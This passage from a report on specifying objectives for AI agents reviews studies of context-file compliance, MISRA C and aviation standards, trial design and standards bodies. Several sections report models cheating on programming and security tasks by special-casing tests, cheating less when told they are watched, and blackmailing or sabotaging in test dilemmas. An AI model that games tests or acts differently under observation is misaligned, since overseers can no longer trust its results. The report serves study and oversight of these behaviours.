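On average, agents complied with an instruction in 59.8% of the relevant commits, but they always followed 54.4% of the instructions, never followed 37.3%, and sometimes followed the other 8.3%. This split is partly due to small samples, since half of the instructions had three relevant commits or fewer, and an instruction with a single commit can score only 0% or 100%. But even among instructions with at least five relevant commits, agents followed 86% either always or never.

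Faulty scripts may explain more of the split. When one of the researchers inspected 94 accepted scripts, only 67 (71.3%) correctly measured what the instruction asked for. The most common fault was to treat an example in the context file as a requirement, such as one particular file name. Such a script would fail nearly every commit, which probably explains some of the instructions that agents "never" followed. Other errors made agents look more compliant than they were, because most of the scripts (62.3%) reported compliance when a commit contained nothing relevant to check. The researchers filtered out such commits, but imperfectly.

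Compliance also varied with the subject of the instruction. Agents followed instructions about how to write code more often (63.6%) than instructions about testing (49.2%), and the difference remained when the researchers dropped the instructions with the least evidence. Compliance with security instructions averaged 58.6%, but this is harder to judge because only 18 of them remained at the end.

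If the split is even roughly right, spot checks are a poor way to supervise an agent. Voria and colleagues point out that a reviewer who picks five rules the agent always follows learns very little about whether it follows a sixth. Each rule needs its own check, and someone has to verify the checks, since about three in ten of these scripts were wrong.

### Length, position and the order of work

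The agents in those projects might have behaved the same way without a context file, because many instructions describe ordinary good practice. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) avoided this problem by testing an instruction that no model would follow by accident. Claude Code had to begin every new or changed function (a self-contained block of code) with the comment `// @tracked`. Without the instruction, none of 1,669 functions had the comment.

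McMillan then varied the file around the instruction across a total of 1,650 sessions. The table gives the results for the main project and the main model, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| What changed | Share of functions with the comment |
|---|---|
| File of 25, 100, 250 or 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Instruction at the top, a quarter down, in the middle, three quarters down or at the bottom | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
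| One, two or four files | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| Without or with a contradicting instruction in another file | 63.7%, 64.1% |

Chance could explain each of these differences. For file length and contradiction, the evidence favours no effect by about 10 to 1 and 19 to 1, respectively. The evidence for no effect is weaker for position and the number of files, where McMillan could rule out only differences of more than about 6 percentage points.

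So the test doesn't support the common advice to keep such files under about 300 lines. But it covered only one simple instruction in files of up to 500 lines, and the extra lines were ordinary project information. A file with hundreds of competing prohibitions might well give a different result.

The task mattered much more. Compliance was 84.4% when the agent built a button and 45.1% when it reorganised an existing sidebar. It also tended to fall as the agent wrote more code in a session. On average, each further function lowered the odds of compliance by 5.6%. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so

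odds after n more functions = starting odds × 0.944ⁿ

An agent that starts at 80% compliance has odds of complying of 80/20, or 4. After ten more functions, the odds fall to 4 × 0.944¹⁰ ≈ 2.25, which is 69% compliance. After twenty, they fall to about 1.26, or 56%.

The decline varied by task. The odds fell by 17% per function on a task that built an analytics page, but there was no overall decline on one that added a login system. McMillan noticed this pattern only while analysing the data, so someone should repeat the test before others rely on the result. In sessions where the agent left out the comment at least once, it typically first did so at the fourth function, but it still included the comment in 55% of the functions after that, so it had not simply forgotten the instruction.

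The instruction's wording probably didn't cause these omissions, since it was a single unambiguous line and the agent sometimes acknowledged it explicitly before leaving out the comment. McMillan's scoring program found every missing comment automatically. A team could run a similar program after each task and send the agent back to add any missing comments, much as Prifti and colleagues used software to return fixes that failed a check.

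The results also depended on the model. With the same file, Claude Opus 4.6 complied less often (54.9%) than Claude Sonnet 4.6 (67.7%), although Opus was the more capable model.

### The wording of a prohibition

Layout made little difference to an instruction that cost the agent nothing to follow. Wording can make a large difference when breaking a rule would help the agent finish its task. Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 a set of 60 programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating, and it cheated on 22. One added sentence cut that number:

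- to 8 if the sentence announced that an AI reviewer would read the transcript;
- to 6 if it announced that a person would review the work;
- to 6 if it was "This session is recorded."; and
- to 1 if it was "Do not special-case tests to make them pass."

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect across 22 models on security exercises. The share of exercises on which a model tried to cheat fell from 33.0% with no instruction to 18.6% with a plain prohibition and 8.5% with a strict one. The paper also cites an earlier experiment on programming tasks in which stricter instructions cut cheating from over 85% to as low as 1%. Wording can also affect what an agent does once it is stuck. In a small test in *The Troy Moment* (Zhang, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 reported the problem to a person in 6 of 6 runs under one set of instructions and 0 of 7 under another.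 It did not break the rule in any of these runs.

These are large effects from adding one sentence, and deployers should make use of them. But they don't justify trusting an agent with money. Breaking a rule in 8.5% of cases is tolerable if the rule concerns the tone of an apology, but if it concerns refunds, the shop would soon lose a lot of money. Even if an agent fails only one of 60 tasks, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 8%.

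### Training on written principles

A model maker can also train a model on a written document, so that it tends to act on the document's principles before any deployer writes an instruction. Anthropic does this with the constitution for its Claude models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments with several kinds of training text. The tests put a model in a fictional dilemma where it could reach its goal by doing something plainly wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer or sabotaging a rival's research.

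The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in similar dilemmas, but its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. They then produced new examples in which the assistant was more likely to explain the values behind its choice, and training on these lowered the rate to about 3%. The assistant behaved well in both sets, so the explanations seem to account for most of the difference between the two results.

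The most efficient training set consisted of conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and the assistant gives advice based on the constitution. Although these conversations didn't resemble the tests, 3 million tokens of them (pieces of text about the size of a short word) worked as well as 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas. In a key preparation step, Claude rewrote each answer with the relevant part of the constitution at hand. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

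In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well. This cut its rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. That is a large improvement given that the training text didn't show how to behave in the test, but the model is still far from reliable.

Good behaviour learned in training may also fail to carry over to new situations. Training directly on test-like dilemmas improved test scores but did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate set of automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained partly this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Kutasov and colleagues call the approach risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer. A published standard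 test for AI objectives would probably have the same problem if model makers trained on it.

In a test involving the sabotage of cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario was not called Claude. This is one test of an older model, but businesses often give their agents their own names, so it would be sensible to test an agent under the name customers will see.

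Few deployers can train a model this way, so the main lesson for them is to find out how the model was trained and tested. Explaining each rule in their instructions, as MISRA does in its guidelines, helps the people who review exceptions and may also help the model. But the experiments changed what the model learned in training, and they did not test whether a reason in a prompt has a similar effect.

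### Sorting the complaints agent's rules

The owner of the invented shop can now decide how to handle each of the agent's rules. Software can enforce some before the agent acts and check others afterwards. The rest depend on the model to follow them.

| Rule | What stands behind it | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Refund no more than €50 on one order without the manager | Enforced | The payment software adds up earlier refunds on the order |
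| Refund no more than €500 a day | Enforced | The payment software stops at the limit |
| Leave complaints about electrical items to staff | Enforced | The order record decides who receives the complaint |
| Never close a complaint that the customer still disputes | Checked afterwards | A customer's reply reopens the complaint, and staff ask a sample of customers a week later |
| Never say that a refund has gone through when it has not | Checked afterwards | Software compares replies that mention refunds with the payment records |
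| Accept a photograph only if it shows the damage | Left to the model | Staff look at 20 photographs a week |
| Apologise politely | Left to the model | Staff read a few replies now and then |

The refund rule, R7, is split in this table because software can enforce all of it except judging the photograph. By Yan's strict standard, a tool like Claude Code has no built-in control that matches R7 as a whole. It could block the refund tool or ask the manager to approve every refund, but it couldn't take earlier refunds into account. Someone has to add a few lines of code to the shop's payment software to do that.

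The choice between enforcing a rule and checking it afterwards depends mostly on whether the shop can undo a mistake. It can reopen a complaint the next morning and apologize, but it may not be able to recover money it has paid out. The owner should also test each check by breaking the rule on purpose, for example by trying to refund €51 or replying to a closed complaint. This takes a few minutes and would expose a check that always reports success.

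For the rules left to the model, the owner can state the forbidden act explicitly, which worked best in Ghosh's test. Starting a new session for each complaint might also help, if the decline that McMillan found applies to refunds as well as code. But the enforced rules give the strongest protection when these rules fail. If the agent accepts a faked photograph, the €50 limit caps the loss on that order.

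Guidance could require every rule to carry a label stating what enforces it, similar to MISRA's labels. If a rule is too important to break and its label is "left to the model", the author would have to redesign part of the system. Suppose the shop's instructions include "Never reveal another customer's address". If the agent can look up any order, that rule depends on the model, and a persistent stranger might talk the agent into breaking it. If the look-up tool returns only the orders of the customer who is writing, the tool never gives the agent another customer's address to reveal.

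## Measure whether following a standard lowers defect rates

Checking that a programmer or an agent followed a rule doesn't establish that following it prevented any harm. People who write standards usually assume that it does. In 2005, seven years after the first edition of the MISRA C coding standard, Hatton argued that a team could correct every violation of the standard and end up with more faults than it started with.

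### How compliance could add faults

A programmer who changes a line to satisfy a rule may break something. Suppose a checking tool flags f lines that contain real faults and g lines that break a rule but do no harm, and each correction adds a new fault with probability p. Correcting everything removes the f faults but involves f + g corrections, so

faults afterwards = (f + g)p

This is more than the original f whenever

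f/g < p/(1 − p)

Hatton put f at about 8 per 1,000 lines, a typical figure for commercial C programs. To estimate g, he ran the checks on seven commercial packages with about 135,000 lines in total, including a racing car's control system. They flagged roughly 35 harmless lines for every real fault, which makes g about 280. For p he used 0.15, from a study of software maintenance that E. Adams published in an IBM journal in 1984. Then

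(8 + 280) × 0.15 ≈ 43

A program that began with 8 faults per 1,000 lines would end up with 43. Full compliance would reduce the number of faults only if fewer than 2.8% of corrections went wrong.

The tool correctly reports that the harmless lines break a rule, but Hatton objects that nobody has connected breaking these rules with a failure. He would keep only rules that measurements have linked to failures, and drop those that concern style or merely sound sensible. Most advice on writing context files would fail this test, but some rules for AI objectives would pass. For example, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues measured how much less often agents cheat when they have a permitted way out of an impossible task.

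The calculation's weak point is that it uses the same p for every correction. *Assessing the Value of Coding Standards* (Boogerd and Moonen, 2008) describes Adams's figure as the risk in correcting a fault. Repairing a fault changes what the program does, but adding braces around a single line should not. A programmer can confirm this by compiling the program before and after adding the braces and comparing the results.

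If harmless lines have their own, lower risk q, compliance adds faults only when fp + gq > f, or

q > f(1 − p)/g = 8 × 0.85/280 ≈ 0.024

About 1 in 41 of the harmless edits would have to go wrong. A formatting tool that adds braces automatically should make mistakes far less often, but a person might not, because misleading indentation could lead them to put two lines inside the braces where only one belongs.

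Other rules are riskier to apply. One of the noisiest in Hatton's data requires every function to have a single exit, and a programmer may have to rearrange the whole function to comply. For that rule, 15% may be about right. The argument is therefore a good reason not to impose every rule on old code that already works, and a team can use MISRA's deviations to avoid doing so. It applies much less to new code, because programmers who know the rules from the start have fewer lines to correct.

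Editing a prompt may be more like rewriting code to meet the single-exit rule than like adding braces, because a new sentence about lost parcels can change how an agent treats broken mugs. The shop's owner can estimate p by running 200 old complaints through the agent before and after each edit and counting the edits that made at least one decision worse. If many did, the owner should edit the prompt only to fix a known problem, not to satisfy a style rule.

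### Whether violations point to faults

Boogerd and Moonen tested whether breaking MISRA C's 2004 rules was linked to real faults at NXP, a chipmaker. Their pilot study covered about 91,000 lines of C that controlled a plug-in television receiver for phones. They followed each line that broke a rule through the project's history and counted a hit if a programmer later changed or deleted it while fixing a fault. Since 17% of all lines were eventually changed or deleted in a fix, a rule was more useful than picking lines at random only if more than 17% of the lines that broke it were hits.

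Only 9 of the 72 rules that the code broke were significantly better than chance, and 29 had no hits. The code violated the rule requiring braces around loops 277 times, and about 1% of those violations were hits. Boogerd and Moonen calculated that if 15% of corrections add a fault, 61 of the 72 rules would not be worth enforcing on this project.

*Evaluating the Relation Between Coding Standard Violations and Faults* (Boogerd and Moonen, 2009) covers about 40 releases of a software component for televisions. It reports that releases with more violations per line did not have more faults per line, and that there was no overall relation across individual files either. Ten of 88 rules predicted which lines contained faults better than chance, but about four would be expected to pass such a test by luck.

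According to Boogerd and Moonen, only one of those ten had also done well in the pilot: Rule 8.1, which requires a program to declare a function before using it. Rule 12.13 may be a second match, based on the pilot's revised tables. Random sets of 9 and 10 rules drawn from the 88 would share about one rule on average (9 × 10/88), so an overlap of one or two is unimpressive. A rule's record on one project is therefore a poor predictor of its record on the next, even within one company.

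The ten rules may still be linked to faults on the television project. Three of them concern conversions between number types, the part of the standard that Hatton had found hopelessly overcomplicated. An architect on the project thought violations of these rules might be connected with known faults, and the team was already correcting them. Boogerd and Moonen suggest starting a long project with a few rules that suit it and adding others once they prove to predict faults well. That would also be a sensible way to build up a set of rules for AI objectives.

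Neither study measured what happens when a team adopts MISRA C. The developers on both projects worked without a coding standard. Boogerd and Moonen note that this made the comparison possible, because a team that followed the standard would already have removed the violations. The studies could show whether violations appeared where the faults were, but not whether removing the violations would have prevented the faults.

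Breaking a rule can predict faults without causing them. Hurried programmers may leave out braces and also get their arithmetic wrong. Missing braces would then predict faults, but adding them would not correct the arithmetic. A method that checks only the original line can also miss a rule's benefits, since braces might stop the next programmer from misreading a condition and making a mistake elsewhere in the file. It also misses repairs that only add new lines, such as a forgotten check on an input.

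Comparisons between releases can mislead too. In the television project, violations of 15 rules tended to rise as faults fell. Boogerd and Moonen suggest that this can happen when a programmer explains each repair in a style of comment that MISRA C bans, adding violations while removing faults.

### Later studies of static analysis

Later researchers have mostly studied Java, using general checking tools instead of MISRA C. *A Longitudinal Study of Static Analysis Warning Evolution* (Trautsch, Herbold and Grabowski, 2019) examined 54 open-source projects over as many as 17 years. Projects that ran a checker called PMD whenever they built their software had fewer defects for their size. This comparison is closer to measuring adoption.

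However, projects that ran PMD did not remove its warnings significantly faster than projects that didn't. If PMD prevented defects by making people correct their code, the warnings should have fallen faster where it was used. A simpler explanation is that careful teams are more likely to install a checker and also write better code. PMD may still have helped in ways that warning counts don't show.

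In *Are automated static analysis tools worth it?* (Trautsch, Herbold and Grabowski, 2021), the same researchers later looked at individual changes in 23 projects. They used 1,723 bugs for which at least three of four people had agreed on the lines responsible. On some measures, changes that introduced a bug had more warnings than other changes, but the difference was negligible. They also cite a test in which three other checkers together found only 27 of 594 real bugs. *Some SonarQube Issues have a Significant but Small Effect on Faults and Changes* (2019) states a similar conclusion in its title.

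These results are poor evidence about MISRA C, because Java prevents many of the memory errors that C allows. But they suggest that a team should expect a small benefit from a long general list of rules. The most direct way to measure a standard's effect would be to assign some teams to follow it and others to work without it, and none of the studies did this.

### Aviation's good record

Functional safety standards seem to have better evidence behind them, at least in aviation. DO-178B was the 1992 edition of the aviation software standard. *The Efficacy of DO-178B* (Daniels, 2014) reports that more than 22,000 certified jets were in service and that nobody had attributed the loss of an airliner carrying passengers to a software failure.

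Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, qualify that record. In both, flight-control software acted on false sensor readings and repeatedly pushed the nose down. The software did what its requirements specified. Daniels had already reported the same pattern in most software-related airliner incidents, where the program correctly carried out a requirement that turned out to be unsafe.

Daniels could not tell which part of DO-178B was responsible for the good results. Nobody had published defect rates for software developed under it, or shown that any one of its objectives worked. Andy German had analysed the avionics code of a military transport aircraft and found no significant difference in anomaly rates between Level A and Level B code, although Level A is supposed to be safer.

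Factors other than the standard may deserve some of the credit. Rushby suggested that experience, caution and a strong safety culture had helped, and worried that outsourcing might weaken them. Pilots also prevent accidents when software fails. In 2005, a software flaw caused a Boeing 777 near Perth to give its crew contradictory speed warnings and climb unexpectedly, but the pilot disconnected the autopilot and landed safely. Accident counts leave out failures like this one, and a shop's AI agent that works all night has no person watching who could step in.

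Companies that want to save money argue that some of the standard's objectives are unnecessary. Daniels fears that, without knowing which objectives work, they could drop the one that has been preventing accidents.

In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway ask what it would mean for such a standard to work. It might catch particular mistakes, give people justified confidence that a system is safe, teach developers good habits, keep incompetent companies out of the market, or simply give inspectors the power to demand changes. If a standard only kept out incompetent companies, the systems built under it could have an excellent safety record even if none of the required activities ever found a fault.

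Each way of testing a standard has a drawback. Accidents are the outcome that matters most, but they are too rare for researchers to compare two good standards by counting them. Records of smaller faults could help, but companies are reluctant to share them. Researchers can test one required activity at a time, but its value may depend on the others. They can also survey assessors to check that they all interpret a requirement the same way. Disagreement among assessors would be a problem, but even if they agree, the standard may not prevent accidents.

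Daniels proposed an experiment with existing open-source software. One team would check it to Level D, while another would check it to Level C and then do the extra work for Levels B and A. Comparing the defects found with the effort spent would show what each level adds. The experiment is practical, but with only one team at each starting level, the researchers could mistake a difference in the teams' skill for an effect of the standard. Because the software would already exist, the experiment would also measure only how well checking against the standard finds defects.

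The evidence on IEC 61508 is even weaker. Graydon and Holloway list it among the standards whose effectiveness is largely unknown. It covers many kinds of equipment in many industries, often through standards adapted from it, so it has no single accident record like that of passenger aviation.

Certification can also fail to lower defect rates. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) contrasts aviation's well-regarded certification process with the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products. Microsoft spent many millions of dollars to have Windows 2000 certified. Its successor, Windows Server 2003, had about half Windows 2000's rate of critical vulnerabilities even before it was certified. Microsoft attributed the improvement to steps taken during development, such as working out how attackers might get in and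 running static analysis on the code.

The comparison comes from Microsoft, where a committee member had worked on it, and a later version might have improved anyway. But the National Research Council's explanation for the failure is convincing. Evaluators concentrated on documents and on security features such as access controls, while attackers looked for a mistake anywhere in the product. Guidance for AI objectives could fail the same way if an assessor read the shop's refund policy but didn't notice that the agent could also issue vouchers.

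### What context files do to an agent's results

Coding agents provide the closest evidence for AI, because researchers can run the same task with and without a context file. Such experiments have to check separately whether the agent followed the file's instructions and whether the instructions helped. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) compares the first check to confirming that a patient received a treatment, and the second, which uses the task's success and cost, to finding out whether the treatment worked.

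*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four combinations of agent and model on real Python programming problems. Of these problems, 138 came from 12 projects whose developers had written context files, and 300 came from popular projects that had none. A language model also wrote context files for both sets. Automated tests checked whether each agent had solved the problem.

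The files written by a language model did not significantly change the success rate and raised costs by 20% on one set of problems and 23% on the other. Developers' own files raised success by 2.4% on average, which could easily be chance, and raised costs by up to 19%. The agents did act on the files, using a package tool called uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which helps explain the higher cost.

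Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) seem to have found the opposite in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*. They ran OpenAI's Codex on 124 small changes from ten projects, with and without the developers' AGENTS.md files. With a file, the median run time fell from 99 seconds to 70, and the agent's median text output fell by 17%.

| Study | Tasks | Effect on success | Effect on time or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
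| Gloaguen and colleagues | 138, with developers' files | Up 2.4%, within chance | Cost up by as much as 19% |
| Gloaguen and colleagues | 438, with files written by a model | No significant change | Cost up 20–23% |
| Lulla and colleagues | 124, with developers' files | Not measured | Median time down 29%, output down 17% |

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different things. Lulla and colleagues inspected 50 of the changes only to make sure that the agent had made a serious attempt, and did not test whether the changes were correct. Their study therefore doesn't contradict the finding that context files leave the success rate about the same.

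The two teams also measured cost differently. Gloaguen and colleagues measured the total cost in dollars. *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (2026) describes Lulla and colleagues' result as a cut of about 20% in generation costs, but that figure covers only the text the agent wrote. The agent read about 60 tokens for each token it wrote, and the amount it read did not change significantly.

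The studies also differed in their tasks and files. Lulla and colleagues used changes of no more than 100 lines and chose files that described the project, its structure and conventions. Gloaguen and colleagues included much larger changes and a wider range of files. A description of the project may save more time on a small job, when most of the work is finding the code to change. However, Gloaguen and colleagues found that such descriptions did not help agents reach the relevant files sooner.

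The findings still conflict on whether a developer's file makes a model write more or less. Gloaguen and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 produced about 20% more reasoning text with the file, while Lulla and colleagues found that a closely related model wrote less. Lulla and colleagues did not test correctness, so we cannot tell whether their agent finished sooner because it knew where to look or because it checked less of its work.

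*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reports 288 runs of Claude Code and Codex, in which context files had no measurable effect on either agent's success. Khatri inspected runs that had narrowly failed and found that the agents had usually made an engineering mistake that no fact about the project would have prevented. But with only 17 tasks, the study had about a 40% chance of missing even a change of 30 percentage points.

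A compiler project's file included a warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. With that warning, Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 2.4 times per task instead of 3.7 and finished about 23% sooner. This result could be chance, since it comes from only five tasks, and Codex showed no such gain. Still, it makes sense that a file saves time when it contains a fact the agent would otherwise learn slowly.

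None of these experiments shows whether instructions prevent harm. A rule such as "Never commit directly to the main branch" doesn't help an agent fix a bug, so it could prevent every such commit without changing the success rate. Gloaguen and colleagues name security as a subject for future work. Their results are a good reason to leave general project descriptions out of a context file, but not to leave out limits on what the agent may do.

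### A trial of guidance for objectives

Testing guidance for objectives would require a different experiment, in which researchers vary what the developers know. They could ask a few hundred developers to set up a complaints agent for the same invented shop. Each developer would write the instructions, choose the permissions and decide which complaints go to staff. A random half of the developers would receive the guidance, and the rest would receive the model maker's ordinary documentation. Both groups would have the same amount of time, so that the guidance group could not do better just by working longer.

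The researchers would then run every agent on simulated complaints. Before starting, they would define bad outcomes, such as paying an unjustified refund, closing a disputed complaint or claiming that a payment had gone through when it had not. Graders should not know which developers had the guidance. They should also count complaints resolved correctly without help from staff, because an agent could avoid every bad outcome by passing every complaint to the manager and resolving none itself.

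The size of the trial depends on how common bad outcomes are. If the guidance lowers their rate from a to b, the number of independent tasks needed in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (a − b)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. For a fall from 4% to 2%,

n = 7.84 × (0.0384 + 0.0196) / 0.0004 ≈ 1,140

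The tasks are independent only if each comes from a different developer. When one developer's agent handles many complaints, one bad instruction can spoil dozens of them. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying n by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of complaints per developer and r, from 0 to 1, measures how similar one developer's results are to each other. The table assumes r is 0.1.

| Complaints per developer | Complaints per group | Developers per group |
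|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,140 | 1,140 |
| 5 | 1,600 | 320 |
| 20 | 3,300 | 165 |
| 100 | 12,400 | 124 |

Simulating complaints costs less than recruiting developers, so 20 complaints per developer looks like a reasonable compromise. Using 100 would reduce each group by only about 40 developers and nearly quadruple the grading. However, the value of r is a guess. If r were 0.3, the trial would need about 380 developers per group at 20 complaints each, so the researchers should estimate r in a small pilot first.

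They could make the trial smaller by choosing situations in which agents often fail. When Kouremetis and colleagues told models not to cheat on security exercises, the share of exercises in which the models tried to cheat fell from 33.0% to 18.6%. Detecting a change that large takes only about 140 independent tasks per group. But the shop could not use results from deliberately difficult complaints to estimate the number of bad outcomes in an ordinary week, so the trial should include a sample of ordinary complaints too.

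The pilot should also use the same models as the main trial. Khatri found that 6 of the 15 tasks given to both agents were borderline for one but not the other. A complaint that every version of an agent gets right, or every version gets wrong, cannot show whether the guidance helps.

Some developers will receive the guidance and ignore it. The main analysis should still count them in the guidance group, because a standard that people find too tedious to follow will not help in practice. The researchers can separately record how many specifications met each rule. If the developers followed the guidance and the agents still caused as much harm, the rules need changing. If hardly anyone followed it, the problem may be how it was presented.

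A further trial could also address Daniels's worry about not knowing which part of a standard works. If the standard had ten rules, each developer could receive five at random, so about half of the developers would have any given rule. But detecting a small effect, such as a rule that lowers the rate of bad outcomes from 3.0% to 2.7%, would take about 48,000 independent tasks per group. The trial could identify the few rules that matter most, but judging the rest would require other evidence.

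The specifications are text and settings, so the researchers can keep them and rerun them when a new model comes out. They would have to adapt the tools and grade the new results, but not recruit the developers again. MISRA never had such a cheap way to test its rules, because no carmaker would pay 300 teams to write the same engine controller.

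## Choose who issues the guidance and how often it is revised

Whoever publishes guidance for AI objectives will also have to correct it, as MISRA has done with its C rules since 1998. The publisher could be an industry consortium, an international standards body, a government institute or the model makers. They work at very different speeds, and they also differ in their reasons for wanting the job, their knowledge of models and their influence with deployers.

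### How MISRA C began

MISRA started in 1990 as a project in SafeIT, a British government research programme, and published general guidelines for vehicle software in November 1994. *The MISRA C Coding Standard* (Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill, 2018) traces MISRA C to one paragraph in those guidelines, which advised developers to consider using only a restricted part of a programming language.

Ford and Land Rover were each writing in-house rules for C at the time, and the industry recognised that a shared set would be more useful. The first edition of the shared rules came out in July 1998, nearly four years after the general guidelines. Volunteers continued the work after government funding ended. According to MISRA, an independent not-for-profit company has managed it since 2021.

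| Edition | Published | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| MISRA C:1998 | July 1998 | First edition, for vehicle software |
| MISRA C:2004 | October 2004 | Extended to critical systems in every industry |
| MISRA C:2012 | March 2013 | More precise wording, and support for the 1999 version of C |
| Amendment 1 | April 2016 | 14 more guidelines, mainly for data security |
| MISRA C:2023 | 2023 | Combined the 2012 edition with its later amendments |
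| MISRA C:2025 | March 2025 | 79 changes to guidelines, most of them informative or editorial |

Ford and Land Rover used C but did not define it. People had often asked the committee that does define it to remove the language's traps. Bagnara and colleagues think this request is misguided, because the traps come from the same features that make C fast and easy to adapt to new processors. The committee also listens to compiler makers and avoids changes that would break old programs. The carmakers could get safer code sooner by restricting how they used C.

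For AI objectives, the equivalent of Ford and Land Rover would be two retailers that discover they are both writing rules for AI agents that handle refunds. They would know which mistakes cost them money, and they would have to use the rules they wrote. They would know less about why a model fails to follow a sentence in those rules, so they would need help from model makers or researchers.

A consortium also attracts companies that sell help with compliance. In 2018, the chairmen of the MISRA C and MISRA C++ working groups both worked for LDRA, which sells checking tools. Their experience probably helped MISRA write rules that software can check. But a longer standard gives a tool company more to sell, and Hatton's main complaint was that MISRA C had too many rules that nobody had linked to failures.

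MISRA was slow to follow changes in C. It first supported the 1999 version in 2013, and in 2018 it was still working on support for the 2011 version. Carmakers could wait because compilers for older versions of C still worked. Developers who build on an AI model have less choice when their provider retires it.

### How an international standard gets published

ISO and IEC write standards through committees of national standards bodies, such as BSI in Britain and DIN in Germany. A full international standard goes through six stages:

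1. A national body or a committee proposes the project. The committee's members vote on it, and several of them have to promise experts.
2. The experts write working drafts.
3. The committee's members comment on a committee draft, and the experts revise it, sometimes more than once.
4. All the national bodies can vote on the draft standard over 12 weeks. It passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
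5. If the experts then make technical changes, the national bodies vote on a final draft over eight weeks.
6. ISO and IEC publish the standard. They review it at least every five years.

Committees normally plan for a standard to take 18, 24 or 36 months to develop. A technical specification is quicker because the committee's own members approve it, without the vote in stage 4.

TS 22440, the planned requirements for AI in functional safety, is taking this quicker route. Even so, the committee vote on Part 3 came almost two years after registration, and if the series is published in early 2027, it will have taken more than two and a half years.

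The long ISO process gives the issuer authority that is hard to get any other way. A buyer in one country can put an ISO standard into a contract with a supplier in another, and neither side will suspect the other of having written it. But the experts who draft the standard need employers who will pay for years of meetings. Online shops, where people write the most casual instructions, can afford this less easily than large manufacturers or certification companies, so they would have the least say in the standard.

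### What NIST has published on agents

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a programme specifically for agents. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. The launch notice, NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, describes three pillars:

- helping industry to develop standards for agents, and keeping the United States in a leading position in international standards bodies;
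- supporting open-source protocols that let agents work with one another and with other software; and
- research on the security and identity of agents.

Under the first pillar, NIST will hold technical meetings, look for gaps in existing standards and write voluntary guidelines that industry can use in its own standards, according to the programme's page, *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). NIST therefore plans to support standards organisations rather than replace them.

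The work on security has moved quickly. CAISI had already asked for comments on 8 January, in NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). In May, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) published the *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*. Commenters widely agreed that agents bring new security threats and that these threats discourage companies from adopting agents. They suggested that government could offer guidance on implementation and promote standards.

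In a February draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST asked how a company should identify its agents and how existing standards might need to change. By late October, there was a series of blog posts on agent identity, the second being Booth (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. In another post, NIST argues that each agent needs its own identifier, credentials and rights, tied to the person or system that operates it.

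This work is relevant to objectives because permissions are one way to specify them. If the shop's complaints agent uses the manager's login, the payment software cannot distinguish the agent's refund requests from the manager's. If the agent has its own account, the shop can give it a €50 limit without limiting the manager, and the log will show which of them paid each refund.

The three pillars do not cover how to write a reward function, a prompt or a policy document. But one sentence in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026) recommends telling agents what their task covers and which "bounds, restrictions, or rules of engagement" apply.

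That is good advice, but it would not have helped the shop much. It rules out "Be fair with refunds", which contains no limit, but arguably allows "Refund up to €50 if the item arrived damaged or late", which is still ambiguous. The practices are also voluntary, and NIST and its partners wrote them mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents.

### A new name for the same centre

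The centre behind the initiative is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It still used that name on 24 November, when it asked for comments on the draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

In late September, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in everything except statutory documents (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The order defines the new term as whatever US law already calls AI, so the meaning did not change. California's governor then ordered state agencies to keep the old term. Anyone looking for American guidance on agents now has to search for both terms.

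US law defines AI as a system that works towards "a given set of human-defined objectives", but NIST's programme for agents has no pillar on how people should define those objectives.

The renaming shows how exposed a government institute is to politics, though it did little harm by itself. It was the centre's second new name in about 16 months, after it stopped being the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025. The centre's stated purpose is also national. The launch notice refers to "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier", which is an awkward introduction to guidance that developers in other countries are supposed to adopt.

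### How model makers rank instructions

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude already affect every deployer who builds on those companies' models. Both explain whose instructions a model should follow when instructions conflict.

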